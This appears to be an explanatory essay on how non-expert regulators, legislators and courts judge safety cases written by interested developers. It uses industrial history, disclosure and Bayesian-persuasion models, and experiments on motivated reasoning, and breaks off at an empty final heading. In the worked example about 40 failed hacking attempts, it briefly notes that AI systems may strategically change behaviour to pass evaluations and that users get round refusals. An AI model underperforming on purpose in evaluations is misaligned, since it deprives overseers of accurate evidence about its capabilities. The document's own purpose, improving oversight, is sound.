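# How Non-Expert Decision-Makers Judge Safety Cases from Interested Developers

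## What a safety case is and what it means to judge one well

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of oil platforms, nuclear plants and railways write them, as do makers of military aircraft and self-driving cars, and since 2024 researchers have proposed them for the most capable AI models. The company that writes the case usually wants something from it, such as a licence or permission to launch, and the people who grant the permission often cannot check the argument themselves. The question is whether their decisions depend on the quality of the argument or on how skilfully the company presents it. No experiment appears to have given legislators or judges real AI safety cases and measured how often they approve bad ones, so any answer has to come from theory, experiments on related tasks and the records of other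 industries.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the standard the system must meet, such as a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, mean the system meets it. The evidence supports those claims and includes test results, mathematical models and expert judgements. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as the version of the system, who may use it and for how long.

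A safety case needs more than test reports. The writer also has to explain why those tests are enough, and the reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight. The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated", which would undermine the claim even if the reading is on file and the arithmetic is correct. They sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories, including logical fallacies, invalid evidence, faulty requirements and deliberate sabotage. Their sample was small (six safety arguments from ten papers) because few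 safety cases are public, and they left it to later work to test whether the list helps reviewers in practice.

### From Piper Alpha to frontier AI

The nuclear industry already used safety cases in the 1980s, but they became a general requirement offshore only after a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers there restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The first, which Thompson and Taylor quote in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The British government accepted all the recommendations. It also transferred responsibility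 for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which oversaw oil and gas development as well, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator.

Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's new offshore division, contrasted this in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* with the 1984 rules for hazardous plants on land, which only required companies to supply certain information. An offshore operator would have to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and HSE would have to accept or reject the demonstration. The burden of proof stayed with the operator, but Barrell thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then give no verdict on it.

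A regulator needs staff who can judge safety cases. Barrell's division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years. The rules took effect on 31 May 1993, and operators submitted 215 safety cases for existing installations and designs, all but one of them on time, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. The revised regulations of 2005 made it an offence to operate an installation without a current safety case that the regulator had accepted, according to HSE's guide to them.

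Other industries adopted the method, with mixed results. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Sujan, Habli and colleagues drew on a review of six British industries and found that inexperience had been a problem for regulators as well as companies. They also called for research into whether safety cases work, because evidence was lacking. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues still found little empirical evidence, although they noted that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

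In 2024, several groups, including Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In their scheme, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator or a board of directors acts on it. They argue that AI changes too quickly for regulators to write good fixed rules, and that developers have most of the expertise. This concentration of expertise makes it efficient for the developer to write the argument, but it leaves few people elsewhere who can check it. Buhl and colleagues warn decision-makers against relying on safety cases until reviewers have built up enough capacity, because errors and confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) could otherwise undermine them. One remedy they mention is a rival "risk case"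 in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous. Since then, some legislatures have written safety documentation into AI statutes, and some developers have begun to publish risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models are.

### Who the lay judges are

HSE's assessors are specialists who work from the 36 principles in HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, and can ask the operator follow-up questions. A lay decision-maker has the authority to decide but lacks the expertise to check the technical argument unaided. Several different kinds of bodies fit that description, and they encounter safety arguments in different ways.

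Legislators usually vote on rules for a whole class of products, not on a single system. Before voting, they listen to companies and their critics at hearings or in private meetings. They rarely have to explain which evidence influenced their votes.

The commissioners who head an agency such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide particular applications by vote. They usually have a report from the agency's technical staff, and they may have to defend their reasons in court.

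Courts usually get involved after an injury or after someone has challenged an approval. They normally hear two sides, each with its own experts. The legal question is often narrower than whether the system is safe, such as whether a regulator acted reasonably or a developer was negligent. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use safety cases retrospectively.

Some decision-makers are generalist officials, such as a minister or an agency head, who sign based on what specialist staff tell them, so much depends on the summary they receive. A reviewer may write twenty pages of reservations, and the official may see one paragraph that calls the case acceptable with some caveats. A lay decision-maker with good staff can in effect judge like an expert, provided that the staff's doubts reach the decision-maker and are taken seriously.

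### How the developer's interest gets in without a lie

Even honest companies can produce biased safety cases, and this is a more awkward problem than dishonesty. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looked back on the military safety cases he had examined as head of an official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft. He said they tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. In his explanation, the people writing them set out to argue that the equipment was safe, so they collected reasons why it was safe and did not look hard for ways it might fail. He wanted the documents renamed "risk cases" for that reason.

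A developer's interest can bias a safety case through the choice of tests. The developer decides what to test, under which conditions and when to stop, and each choice can be defensible by itself even when all of them favor the same conclusion. Wording can also mislead. Haddon-Cave borrows an example from the safety engineer Tim Kelly, in which a diagram claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to a hazard log, where the picture is less straightforward. The claim covers only identified hazards, so it leaves out any that nobody looked for. Similarly, an AI developer could write that testers found no evidence of a dangerous ability and let the reader take this as evidence that the ability is absent.

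Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to know what should be there. Bulk can help hide them. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases padded for "thud factor", and of argument diagrams yards long whose complexity gave false comfort. Auditors did not reliably catch these problems. He recalled a witness at Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash who said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

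### Forty failed attempts

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public. In its safety case, the developer claims that the model cannot break into a company's computer network. The evidence is that the model failed in all 40 of its attempts on simulated networks. The developer argues that a model that fails all 40 attempts lacks the ability, and so cannot do the harm. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and they expected early AI safety cases to rely on it.

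Forty failures sound conclusive. Suppose, generously, that the attempts were independent of each other and representative of what real attackers would try. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails all 40 with probability (1 − *p*)^40. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The tests therefore don't rule out a success rate of about 7%. At that rate, someone who tries ten times has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need about 300 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

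And that was the generous reading. An expert would want to know whether it applies, and would raise defeaters like these. The case for release fails, or at least gets much weaker:

- unless the 40 attempts were really separate. Eight tasks run five times each may carry little more information than eight attempts, and eight failures leave an upper bound of about 31%.
- unless the simulated networks resembled the ones that attackers would pick. Unusually well-defended targets make any model look harmless.
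- unless the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, with good tools, generous time limits and many different prompts. Buhl and colleagues, in their own sketch of a case, add a safety margin for a year of expected progress in such techniques.
- unless the model failed because it was unable. If it refused, a user may find a way round the refusal, and people have often managed that.
- unless the model was doing its best. Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may change their behaviour strategically in order to pass evaluations.
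- unless the scoring caught near misses. A model that completes nine steps out of ten has failed the test, but a person with modest skills might supply the tenth.
- unless the developer is releasing the same model that it tested, with the same tools attached.
- unless these were all the attempts.

Some arithmetic illustrates the last of these. Suppose the model's true success rate is 5%. The chance that a batch of 40 attempts contains no successes is then about 13%. If the developer runs five such batches, perhaps with slightly different set-ups, the chance that at least one contains no successes is about 50%. The team may sincerely regard that batch as the best designed and put it in the safety case, where they could truthfully write, "The model failed all 40 attempts in our standard configuration."

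Gohar and colleagues name several of these flaws, including hasty generalisation, arguing from ignorance and omission of key evidence. A lay reader would probably miss most of them. This is a guess, but a fairly safe one, because understanding the upper bound takes some statistics, most of the other doubts occur only to people who know how testers work with AI models, and everything in the document can be accurate. Some questions, such as whether there were other attempts, need no technical training, but a lay reader still has to think of asking them.

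### Counting good decisions

A body that approves a bad safety case has made one mistake, and one mistake says little about how well it judges. What matters is whether it treats good and bad cases differently. Sensitivity to quality is the rate at which a body accepts sound cases minus the rate at which it accepts unsound ones. (Medical statisticians use the same difference to rate diagnostic tests and call it Youden's index.)

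Suppose a commission accepts 80% of the sound cases it receives and 75% of the unsound ones. Its score is the difference, 5 points out of a possible 100. If 70 of every 100 submissions are sound, it accepts 56 sound cases and 22.5 unsound ones, so about 71% of the cases it accepts are sound. If it accepted every case, the figure would be 70%. Its refusals are also little help in identifying unsound cases, since 14 of the 21.5 cases it rejects, or about 65%, are sound. It would still look like a functioning regulator from the outside, because it rejects more than a fifth of submissions.

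The same sum for a few other imaginary bodies, again with 70% of submissions sound:

| Body | Accepts of sound cases | Accepts of unsound cases | Sensitivity | Sound share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 70% |
| The commission above | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 71% |
| The commission, facing more polished presentations | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 71% |
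| A strict body with little discernment | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 74% |
| A discerning body | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 90% |

The third row shows the effect of persuasiveness, which is a presentation's power to change a decision whether or not the argument is sound. Better presentations raise both acceptance rates by ten points. Sensitivity does not change, but the commission accepts three more unsound cases per 100 submissions. The fourth row shows the separate effect of strictness. The strict body approves far fewer dangerous systems, which may matter a lot when a mistake could kill people, but mainly because it rejects nearly every submission. A study that reports only how often officials said yes, or how much a presentation swayed them, does not give enough information to distinguish these bodies.

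### A good argument, a true conclusion and a convinced audience

It is easy to confuse three questions about a safety case: whether the argument is good, whether its conclusion is true, and whether the audience believes it. Official wording encourages this confusion. The UK Ministry of Defence definition that Sujan and colleagues use requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, which combines the effect on the reader with the quality of the reasoning. In its assessment principles, HSE asks for enough detail "to lend conviction to the arguments". Arguments that convince specialist engineers should mostly be sound, but there is no such guarantee with a lay audience.

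The invented developer's model may in fact be unable to break into anything, but the developer's argument from 40 attempts is still poor, and a regulator who approved the release on that basis would have been lucky. A good argument can also reach a false conclusion. Suppose outside experts run thousands of varied attempts with the best available tools and find nothing, but a month after release somebody discovers a new technique that makes the model dangerous. The approval was still reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. In both cases, whether the audience was convinced is a separate question, and the answer may have depended on the executive who gave the presentation.

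Sensitivity to quality concerns the argument, so measuring it requires knowing which safety cases were sound. Experimenters can know this by planting a flaw themselves. For real decisions, researchers mostly have to rely on expert opinion or on what happened afterwards, and outcomes take a long time to be informative when disasters are rare. A system with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without one.

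## Theory: what can be learned from an argument by an interested party

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from someone who wants a particular decision. In most of their models the decision-maker is fully rational and understands any evidence she sees, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what a lay body could learn than to a prediction of what it will learn. That limit depends mostly on what the decision-maker can check and on who chose the tests.

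### When silence gives the developer away

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a party who must tell the truth but may leave things out. They found that a sceptical listener can learn everything the party knows, a result now known as unravelling.

Suppose a developer has tested its system and received a score from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (very safe), with each score equally likely. The developer can either prove its score to the regulator or keep quiet. The higher the regulator thinks the score is, the more users she allows, and the developer wants as many users as possible.

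1. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would estimate 3, the average. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their scores, so they show them.
2. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Developers with a 3 therefore show their scores too.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 speak up.
4. Only developers with a 1 still keep quiet, and the regulator knows it.

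Vague statements unravel in the same way. If a developer proves only that its score is "at least 3", the regulator treats it as a 3. She doesn't need the power to demand documents, as long as she assumes the worst that fits what she has seen. The rule that a reader should presume a system unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise requires roughly the same assumption.

The argument needs several assumptions. The regulator has to be able to verify what the developer shows her, and showing it must cost the developer nothing. She also has to know what the developer wants and that there is a score to show. This last assumption looks especially shaky for AI systems. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and the regulator can't tell which ones. Developers with a 1 or a 2 now keep quiet and blend in with the untested ones. The regulator's best estimate when she meets silence is

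(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.6

so a developer with a 1 gets treated as well as one with a middling score. The invented developer with 40 failed attempts benefits from a similar ambiguity, because nobody outside the company knows how many batches it ran. Costs of disclosure have much the same effect. Details of how a model fails might help attackers or competitors, and once some good developers stay quiet for that reason, bad ones can hide among them.

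Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties helps a decision-maker. If she is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, she may not need competition. If she is less capable, competition doesn't generally suffice, although it can help when the parties' interests are opposed enough. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that an unsophisticated decision-maker in Milgrom and Roberts's model learns only what somebody tells her. She therefore benefits if somebody has a reason to tell her the bad news.

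A lay decision-maker probably won't know all the relevant variables. The regulator in the example knows that a score exists and that it runs from 1 to 5, while a legislator may not know that the number of test batches matters. General suspicion is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because every document leaves out a great deal and a reader who assumed the worst about every omission would reject everything.

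People also fail at this when they know exactly what is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory version of the game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, receivers earned more when it was accurate, and senders could not lie. If receivers were sceptical enough, senders would have reason to hide only the 1s. In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld closely followed their beliefs about what receivers would do, which were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least until they had repeated feedback.

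The experiment's task was about as easy as it could be, with five possible values, an obvious motive and no jargon. Officials have advantages over laboratory participants, such as staff, experience and more at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that a professional regulator would make the same mistake. But feedback remedied the mistake in the experiment, and a body that approves safety cases gets very little feedback when accidents are rare.

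### Claims that nobody can check

A test log that outsiders can reproduce comes close to the verifiable evidence in these models, but much of a safety case does not. A reader cannot check a statement such as "our engineers judge that further testing would not change the result", and the developer loses nothing by making it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If the developer wants the licence whether or not the system is safe, it will make whichever statement most improves its chances, so a rational regulator will learn nothing from the statement.

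Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an interested party can convey some information to a decision-maker when their interests partly overlap. Suppose the right number of users for a system is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100 million. The regulator wants to allow exactly the right number, the developer wants 10 million more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the number allowed and the number it wants. The developer can't credibly claim a precise number. If it knew the right number was 40 million, it would claim 50 million, the regulator would learn to subtract 10 million, and the developer would start claiming more.

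Developers can credibly send two coarse messages. Those whose right number is below 30 million say "small", and the regulator allows 15 million users, the middle of that range. The others say "large", and she allows 65 million. A developer whose right number is exactly 30 million would like 40 million, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If developers wanted at least 25 million extra users, even these two messages would carry no information.

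When a yes-or-no licence is worth billions to the developer, its interests probably overlap little with the decision-maker's. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation can increase the overlap, since a developer that expects to lose from an accident has some reason to want a correct decision. Real safety cases also mix claims that the decision-maker can verify with claims that it can't. In a model by Mezzetti, an expert can choose between full disclosure, partial disclosure and cheap talk, which often lets the expert manipulate the decision-maker.

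### The developer chooses the test

A developer that designs the test can improve its chance of approval without hiding any results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must by law report the full result to a judge. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge is rational and knows the prosecutor wants a conviction. The example carries over to licensing with the same numbers.

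Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and the developer knows no better than the regulator whether its own system is one of them. The regulator approves a system if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test she would refuse everything, and with a perfectly accurate test she would approve 30% of systems. The developer instead picks a test that every safe system passes, along with 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the systems that pass are safe, which just meets the regulator's standard, so she approves all 60. (The model settles ties in the developer's favour.)

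The decision-maker knows exactly how the test works and why the developer chose it, and she still approves twice as many systems as are safe. If approving a safe system and refusing an unsafe one both count as correct, she gets 70 decisions out of 100 right. She would do equally well by refusing everything, because 70 of the 100 systems are unsafe, so only the developer benefits from the test. Yet her record looks fairly discerning, because she approves 100% of safe systems and only 43% of unsafe ones. This 57-point gap resembles a sensitivity score, but it compares safe and unsafe systems rather than sound and unsound arguments. When most submissions are bad, a decision-maker can show a large gap and still do no better than if she had refused them all.

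A stricter standard of proof forces the developer to choose a better test. The developer's highest possible approval rate is the share of safe systems divided by the standard. If 30% of systems are safe, a 90% standard limits the approval rate to 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

| Standard for approval | Unsafe systems that pass | Systems approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
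| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

Strictness appears to have no drawback in this table because every safe system passes every test. Real tests fail some safe systems, so a 99% standard might block nearly everything. The developer also has to guess the standard correctly. If it designs a test for a 50% standard and the regulator wants 60%, she refuses every system that passes, and the approval rate falls from 60% to zero. Similarly, Robertson found that a prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion.

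### What changes if the regulator chooses the test

If accurate tests were free, a regulator who chose the test would pick a perfect one and approve all 30 safe systems and no others. If tests were costly or imperfect, she would pay for more accuracy as long as it was worth the expense. In both cases she would choose the test to learn which systems are safe, rather than to get more approvals, as the developer in the example did.

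A regulator who can't choose the main test may be able to add one of her own. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their judge, who is exactly undecided when she convicts, would gain from even a little more information. In the licensing example, if the regulator runs a second test that never fails a safe system and catches half of the unsafe ones that passed the first, she refuses 15 more unsafe systems and gets 85 decisions right.

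But if the developer knows about the second test in advance, it can make its own test easier, so that 60 of the 70 unsafe systems pass. The regulator catches 30 of them and approves the other 30 along with 30 safe ones, the same result as without her test. The second test would still help if the developer didn't know about it in advance, or if it were good enough. If it caught 80% of unsafe systems, she would get at least 86 decisions right even if every system passed the developer's test.

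A decision-maker can also threaten to refuse whenever any doubt remains. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could bind herself to do this, she would get a fully informative test. But she would have to refuse even a system she thought 95% likely to be safe, which an elected official may find hard when the developer has customers waiting.

The model also assumes that the developer can't fake or bury a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this for drug trials, where companies submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand, and medical journals require them to register a trial before it enrols anyone. They show that in other settings the sender can gain at most what he gains in their model. The assumption is also less restrictive than it looks. According to Kamenica (2019), the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, learns the result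 in private and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. This doesn't cover a developer that runs tests in private and presents its favourite, because it hasn't publicly chosen how much to find out.

The regulator also has to understand the test, and this is where a lay decision-maker is most vulnerable. Suppose she believes that 3/7 of unsafe systems pass, but 80% actually do. She approves 86 systems, 56 of them unsafe, and gets only 44 decisions right. A rational regulator who understands the test never does worse on average than she would without it, because she can always ignore it, but one who misunderstands it can do much worse. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly infer from their results that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be the reason.

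Kamenica and Gentzkow also applied the model to lobbying. In their example, a politician sets a policy on a sliding scale and an interest group decides what study to fund. The group does best by funding either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how far its interests diverge from the politician's. In practice, though, industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that the pay-offs may differ from those in their simple example. The pattern doesn't show which explanation is right, but the first two are the ones that should worry someone reading a safety case.

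The models so far assume that both sides start with the same beliefs. But a developer that has spent years on a system may sincerely think it much safer than the regulator does. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies how a persuader chooses experiments when beliefs differ from the start. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) considers an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but a different initial opinion. In this model, the further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser works to gather information, and the less of it the adviser reveals. An enthusiastic developer may therefore run more tests than a neutral one but report the results to the regulator more selectively.

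### Paying someone to argue the other side

If people with a point to prove work harder, a decision-maker might want one on each side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two partisans can gather more information than one neutral investigator for the same money. Beniers and colleagues restate the set-up. The example below applies it to safety, using invented figures.

A regulator can loosen the restrictions on a system, tighten them or leave them alone. Investigators may find evidence for loosening, evidence for tightening, or both. If they find both, the two cancel out and the regulator leaves the restrictions alone. Each search costs an investigator $1 million worth of effort and has an independent 40% chance of finding something. The regulator can't write an enforceable contract that pays for good evidence, because a court couldn't verify its quality, so she can only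 pay according to her final decision.

Suppose the regulator hires one neutral investigator and promises a bonus whenever the evidence changes her decision. If he searches on one side only, he earns the bonus 40% of the time. If he searches on both sides, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds only 8 percentage points because it may turn up evidence that cancels what he already has. The bonus must therefore be $12.5 million to cover the second search's $1 million cost. On average, the regulator then pays $6 million for two searches that cost $2 million. If each search had a 50% chance of success or better, no bonus would induce him to do both.

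Now suppose she hires two advocates and pays each only when the decision goes that advocate's way. Each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of about $4.2 million is enough. Her expected bill is $2 million, which equals the cost of the work. Kim (2014) found that partisans were also cheaper than impartial investigators when the contract could depend on the information provided.

The comparison is a little unfair to neutral investigators, who do badly in the model because the regulator pays them by the decision. Hardly anyone pays safety inspectors that way, and an inspector on a salary may look at both sides because that is the job. The model gives a reason to add a paid critic, but it doesn't show that independent review fails.

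A developer needs no bonus because the market already rewards it for approval, but someone has to pay the critic, so the two sides have unequal resources. Suppose good evidence exists both for and against approval, but the developer finds the favourable evidence 80% of the time and a poorly funded critic finds the unfavourable evidence only 20% of the time. The regulator sees only favourable evidence in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and only unfavourable evidence in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If she took this evidence at face value, she would loosen the restrictions 16 times as often as she tightened them. She could correct for the difference in budgets, but she would need to know what a well-funded critic would probably have found.

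Laboratory results fit the idea that the cost of evidence affects how much of it each side looks for. *Information Gatekeepers* reports an experiment in which adversaries paid to collect evidence. They collected more when their own costs were low and when their opponent's costs were high. In such a contest, a critic's expensive access to a model therefore harms the regulator in two ways, because the critic searches less and the developer has more reason to keep searching.

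Once a developer has produced strong favourable evidence, the best a critic can usually do is persuade the regulator to keep the status quo. Beniers and colleagues show that a critic who earns nothing for that outcome will then stop searching. Regulators should therefore reward reviewers for preventing a bad approval, even if they never show that the system is dangerous. If the developer goes first, the regulator can adjust the critic's reward to what the developer found and avoid overpaying, although decisions take longer or rest on less information. Reviews of safety cases usually follow that order already.

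Hidden evidence is a more serious problem. Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or conceal what they find. They add that concealment shouldn't arise when searching takes money or effort, because people only look for evidence they would want to present. This doesn't fit a developer testing its own system well, since the developer has to run a test to learn whether the news is good or bad. If the result is bad and only the developer knows it, the critic may have nothing to present. A critic with opposing interests has a motive to reveal bad news, but also needs access to the model and the test records.

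### How a novice can choose between experts

Once two sides have presented their evidence, the judge still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in the philosophy paper *Experts*, asked how a layperson could do this reasonably when two experts disagree and she can't assess their reasoning directly. He considered five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

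Goldman thought that arguments could help even a novice who doesn't understand the premises. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding them, and she can take this as indirect evidence of who knows more. To judge a safety case this way, she needs an exchange between the developer and a critic, since a developer writing alone chooses which objections to answer. If the critic asks whether there were other batches of attempts and the developer changes the subject, a legislator can notice that without knowing any statistics. But this evidence can mislead her, because a company can train its witnesses to respond smoothly, and an honest critic may sound hesitant.

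Goldman holds that a second expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if, given what the first expert said, the second was more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an independent reviewer would endorse a sound claim 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. An endorsement from that reviewer triples the odds that the claim is sound. Endorsements from contractors who would endorse anything add nothing, however many there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle, and argues that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute matters less if the reviewers all worked from one summary that the developer wrote, because a mistake in the summary can mislead all of them.

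Appraisals by other experts include degrees, professional licences and prizes. A legislator may infer from these that an engineer is generally competent, but even a brilliant machine-learning researcher may know little about estimating rare accidents. Somebody also has to judge the appraisers. An auditor's certificate is of little use to a legislator who doesn't know whether the auditor read the test records or only checked that they existed.

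A developer's interest is the easiest of the five to see. It is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but it doesn't show which sentence in the safety case is wrong. Every developer has such an interest, so it doesn't help separate sound cases from unsound ones. Critics may also have interests, such as a rival product or a career built on warnings. Goldman also worried about biases shared by a whole field, which a novice can't detect by comparing its members.

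Track records look more promising. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day, and Goldman used this kind of example to show that novices can sometimes check specialist claims later. But when disasters are rare, a clean record is weak evidence. If one kind of company has a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and another kind has a 1% chance, five years without a disaster raise the odds that a company is the safer kind by less than 5%. Predictions about more frequent events would be a better test. A developer could publish forecasts of what its next model will be able to do, or of how many users will bypass its safeguards, and a legislator could compare the forecasts with the outcomes a year later.

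### When people think the argument through

Goldman asked how a novice ought to use such cues. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out at length in 1986, is an influential account of how people actually use them. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the content of a message. People do more of it when they are able to follow the message and motivated to try, and the quality of the arguments then influences them more. When they lack either the ability or the motivation, they rely more on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

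A 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman varied students' motivation. The students heard a proposal for their university to introduce a compulsory final examination. Some believed it might start the following year and affect them, while others believed it was ten years away. The arguments were either strong or weak, and they supposedly came either from a national commission on higher education or from a class of high-school pupils. Students who expected to sit the examination responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the source mattered more to the others.

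A minister who must sign an approval may have plenty of motivation, especially if an accident would end their career. Ability is the harder condition to meet, because a minister can care about the outcome and still not know what forty failures can rule out. Time, plain explanations and staff who can answer questions all help. The two kinds of influence also mix. A reader who thinks hard about a safety case may still read an ambiguous result more favorably because a famous laboratory produced it.

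Psychologists in this line of research usually choose arguments by testing them beforehand on people similar to their participants, and they call an argument "strong" if it produces mostly favourable thoughts. An unsound argument can meet that standard. A legislator who reads about the forty failed attempts slowly and attentively, without knowing which doubts to raise, might finish more confident than one who only skimmed the summary.

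## Experiments with elected politicians

A decision-maker who can follow the numbers in a safety case may still misread them if they support an unwelcome conclusion. This is called motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to fit a conclusion one already prefers. Psychologists have mostly studied it in students and members of the public, but several teams have run experiments with elected politicians. None of these experiments used a safety case, and their results differ on how well politicians handle evidence.

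### Two schools and a label

In November 2014, political scientists emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to invite them to take a survey, and 954 (39%) took part. Danish councils are responsible for services such as schools and roads, and councillors often disagree about how much of this work private companies should do. Early in the survey, the researchers asked each councillor for their view on this question. Later they showed some councillors a table of parents' satisfaction with two schools and asked which school performed better. The others saw a similar table about road maintenance.

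The councillors had to compare proportions, not totals. In an invented example, a school with 168 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones does better than one with 300 and 100, although 300 is the largest of the four numbers. In the experiment, 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, so only one answer was right. Some councillors saw the schools labelled "A" and "B", while others saw the same figures labelled "public" and "private".

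With neutral names, 73–77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no detectable difference. With the labels, councillors with the strongest views were wrong an estimated 2–16% of the time when the table supported their side, but 39–62% of the time when it didn't (random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time).

The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons and was in the same direction in the fourth, where the public supplier of road maintenance did better. The researchers repeated the survey with 1,006 Danish citizens in 2016 and found a similar bias about schools but not about roads. The bias did not differ significantly between the two samples, so there is no sign that experience with policy information reduced it among the councillors.

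Motivated reasoning may not explain all the wrong answers. A councillor who knows several bad private schools might reasonably doubt one favourable table, although the researchers had asked councillors to judge only the figures. Others may have used the label as a shortcut to avoid the arithmetic. Some may have been giving an opinion, as partisans tend to do when surveys ask factual questions, since they knew the figures were fictitious. This last possibility is the most reassuring, because people who give partisan answers when nothing is at stake may read more carefully when deciding about a real school or AI system.

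### Adding more evidence

A developer might respond to a doubtful legislator by sending more evidence. A third experiment in the same survey tested a similar situation. The councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre on one, three or five kinds of injury. For every kind of injury, one centre succeeded with about 83% of patients and the other with about 75%, so each additional injury gave more evidence in favour of the same centre.

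The influence of prior attitudes seemed to grow with the extra rows, although the researchers had expected it to shrink. When the private centre was better, the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most liked the result and those who most disliked it rose from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of this increase came from the councillors who liked the result, whose accuracy rose from about 77% to 92%, while the others' accuracy changed little.

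The extra evidence seems to have failed to persuade people who disliked what it showed, but the results don't establish that it made politicians worse at reading evidence. Average accuracy across the two groups, roughly calculated, rose slightly from about 63% to 67%. Only one of the four statistical tests on the councillors' results reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the citizens showed no such effect.

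### Asking for reasons

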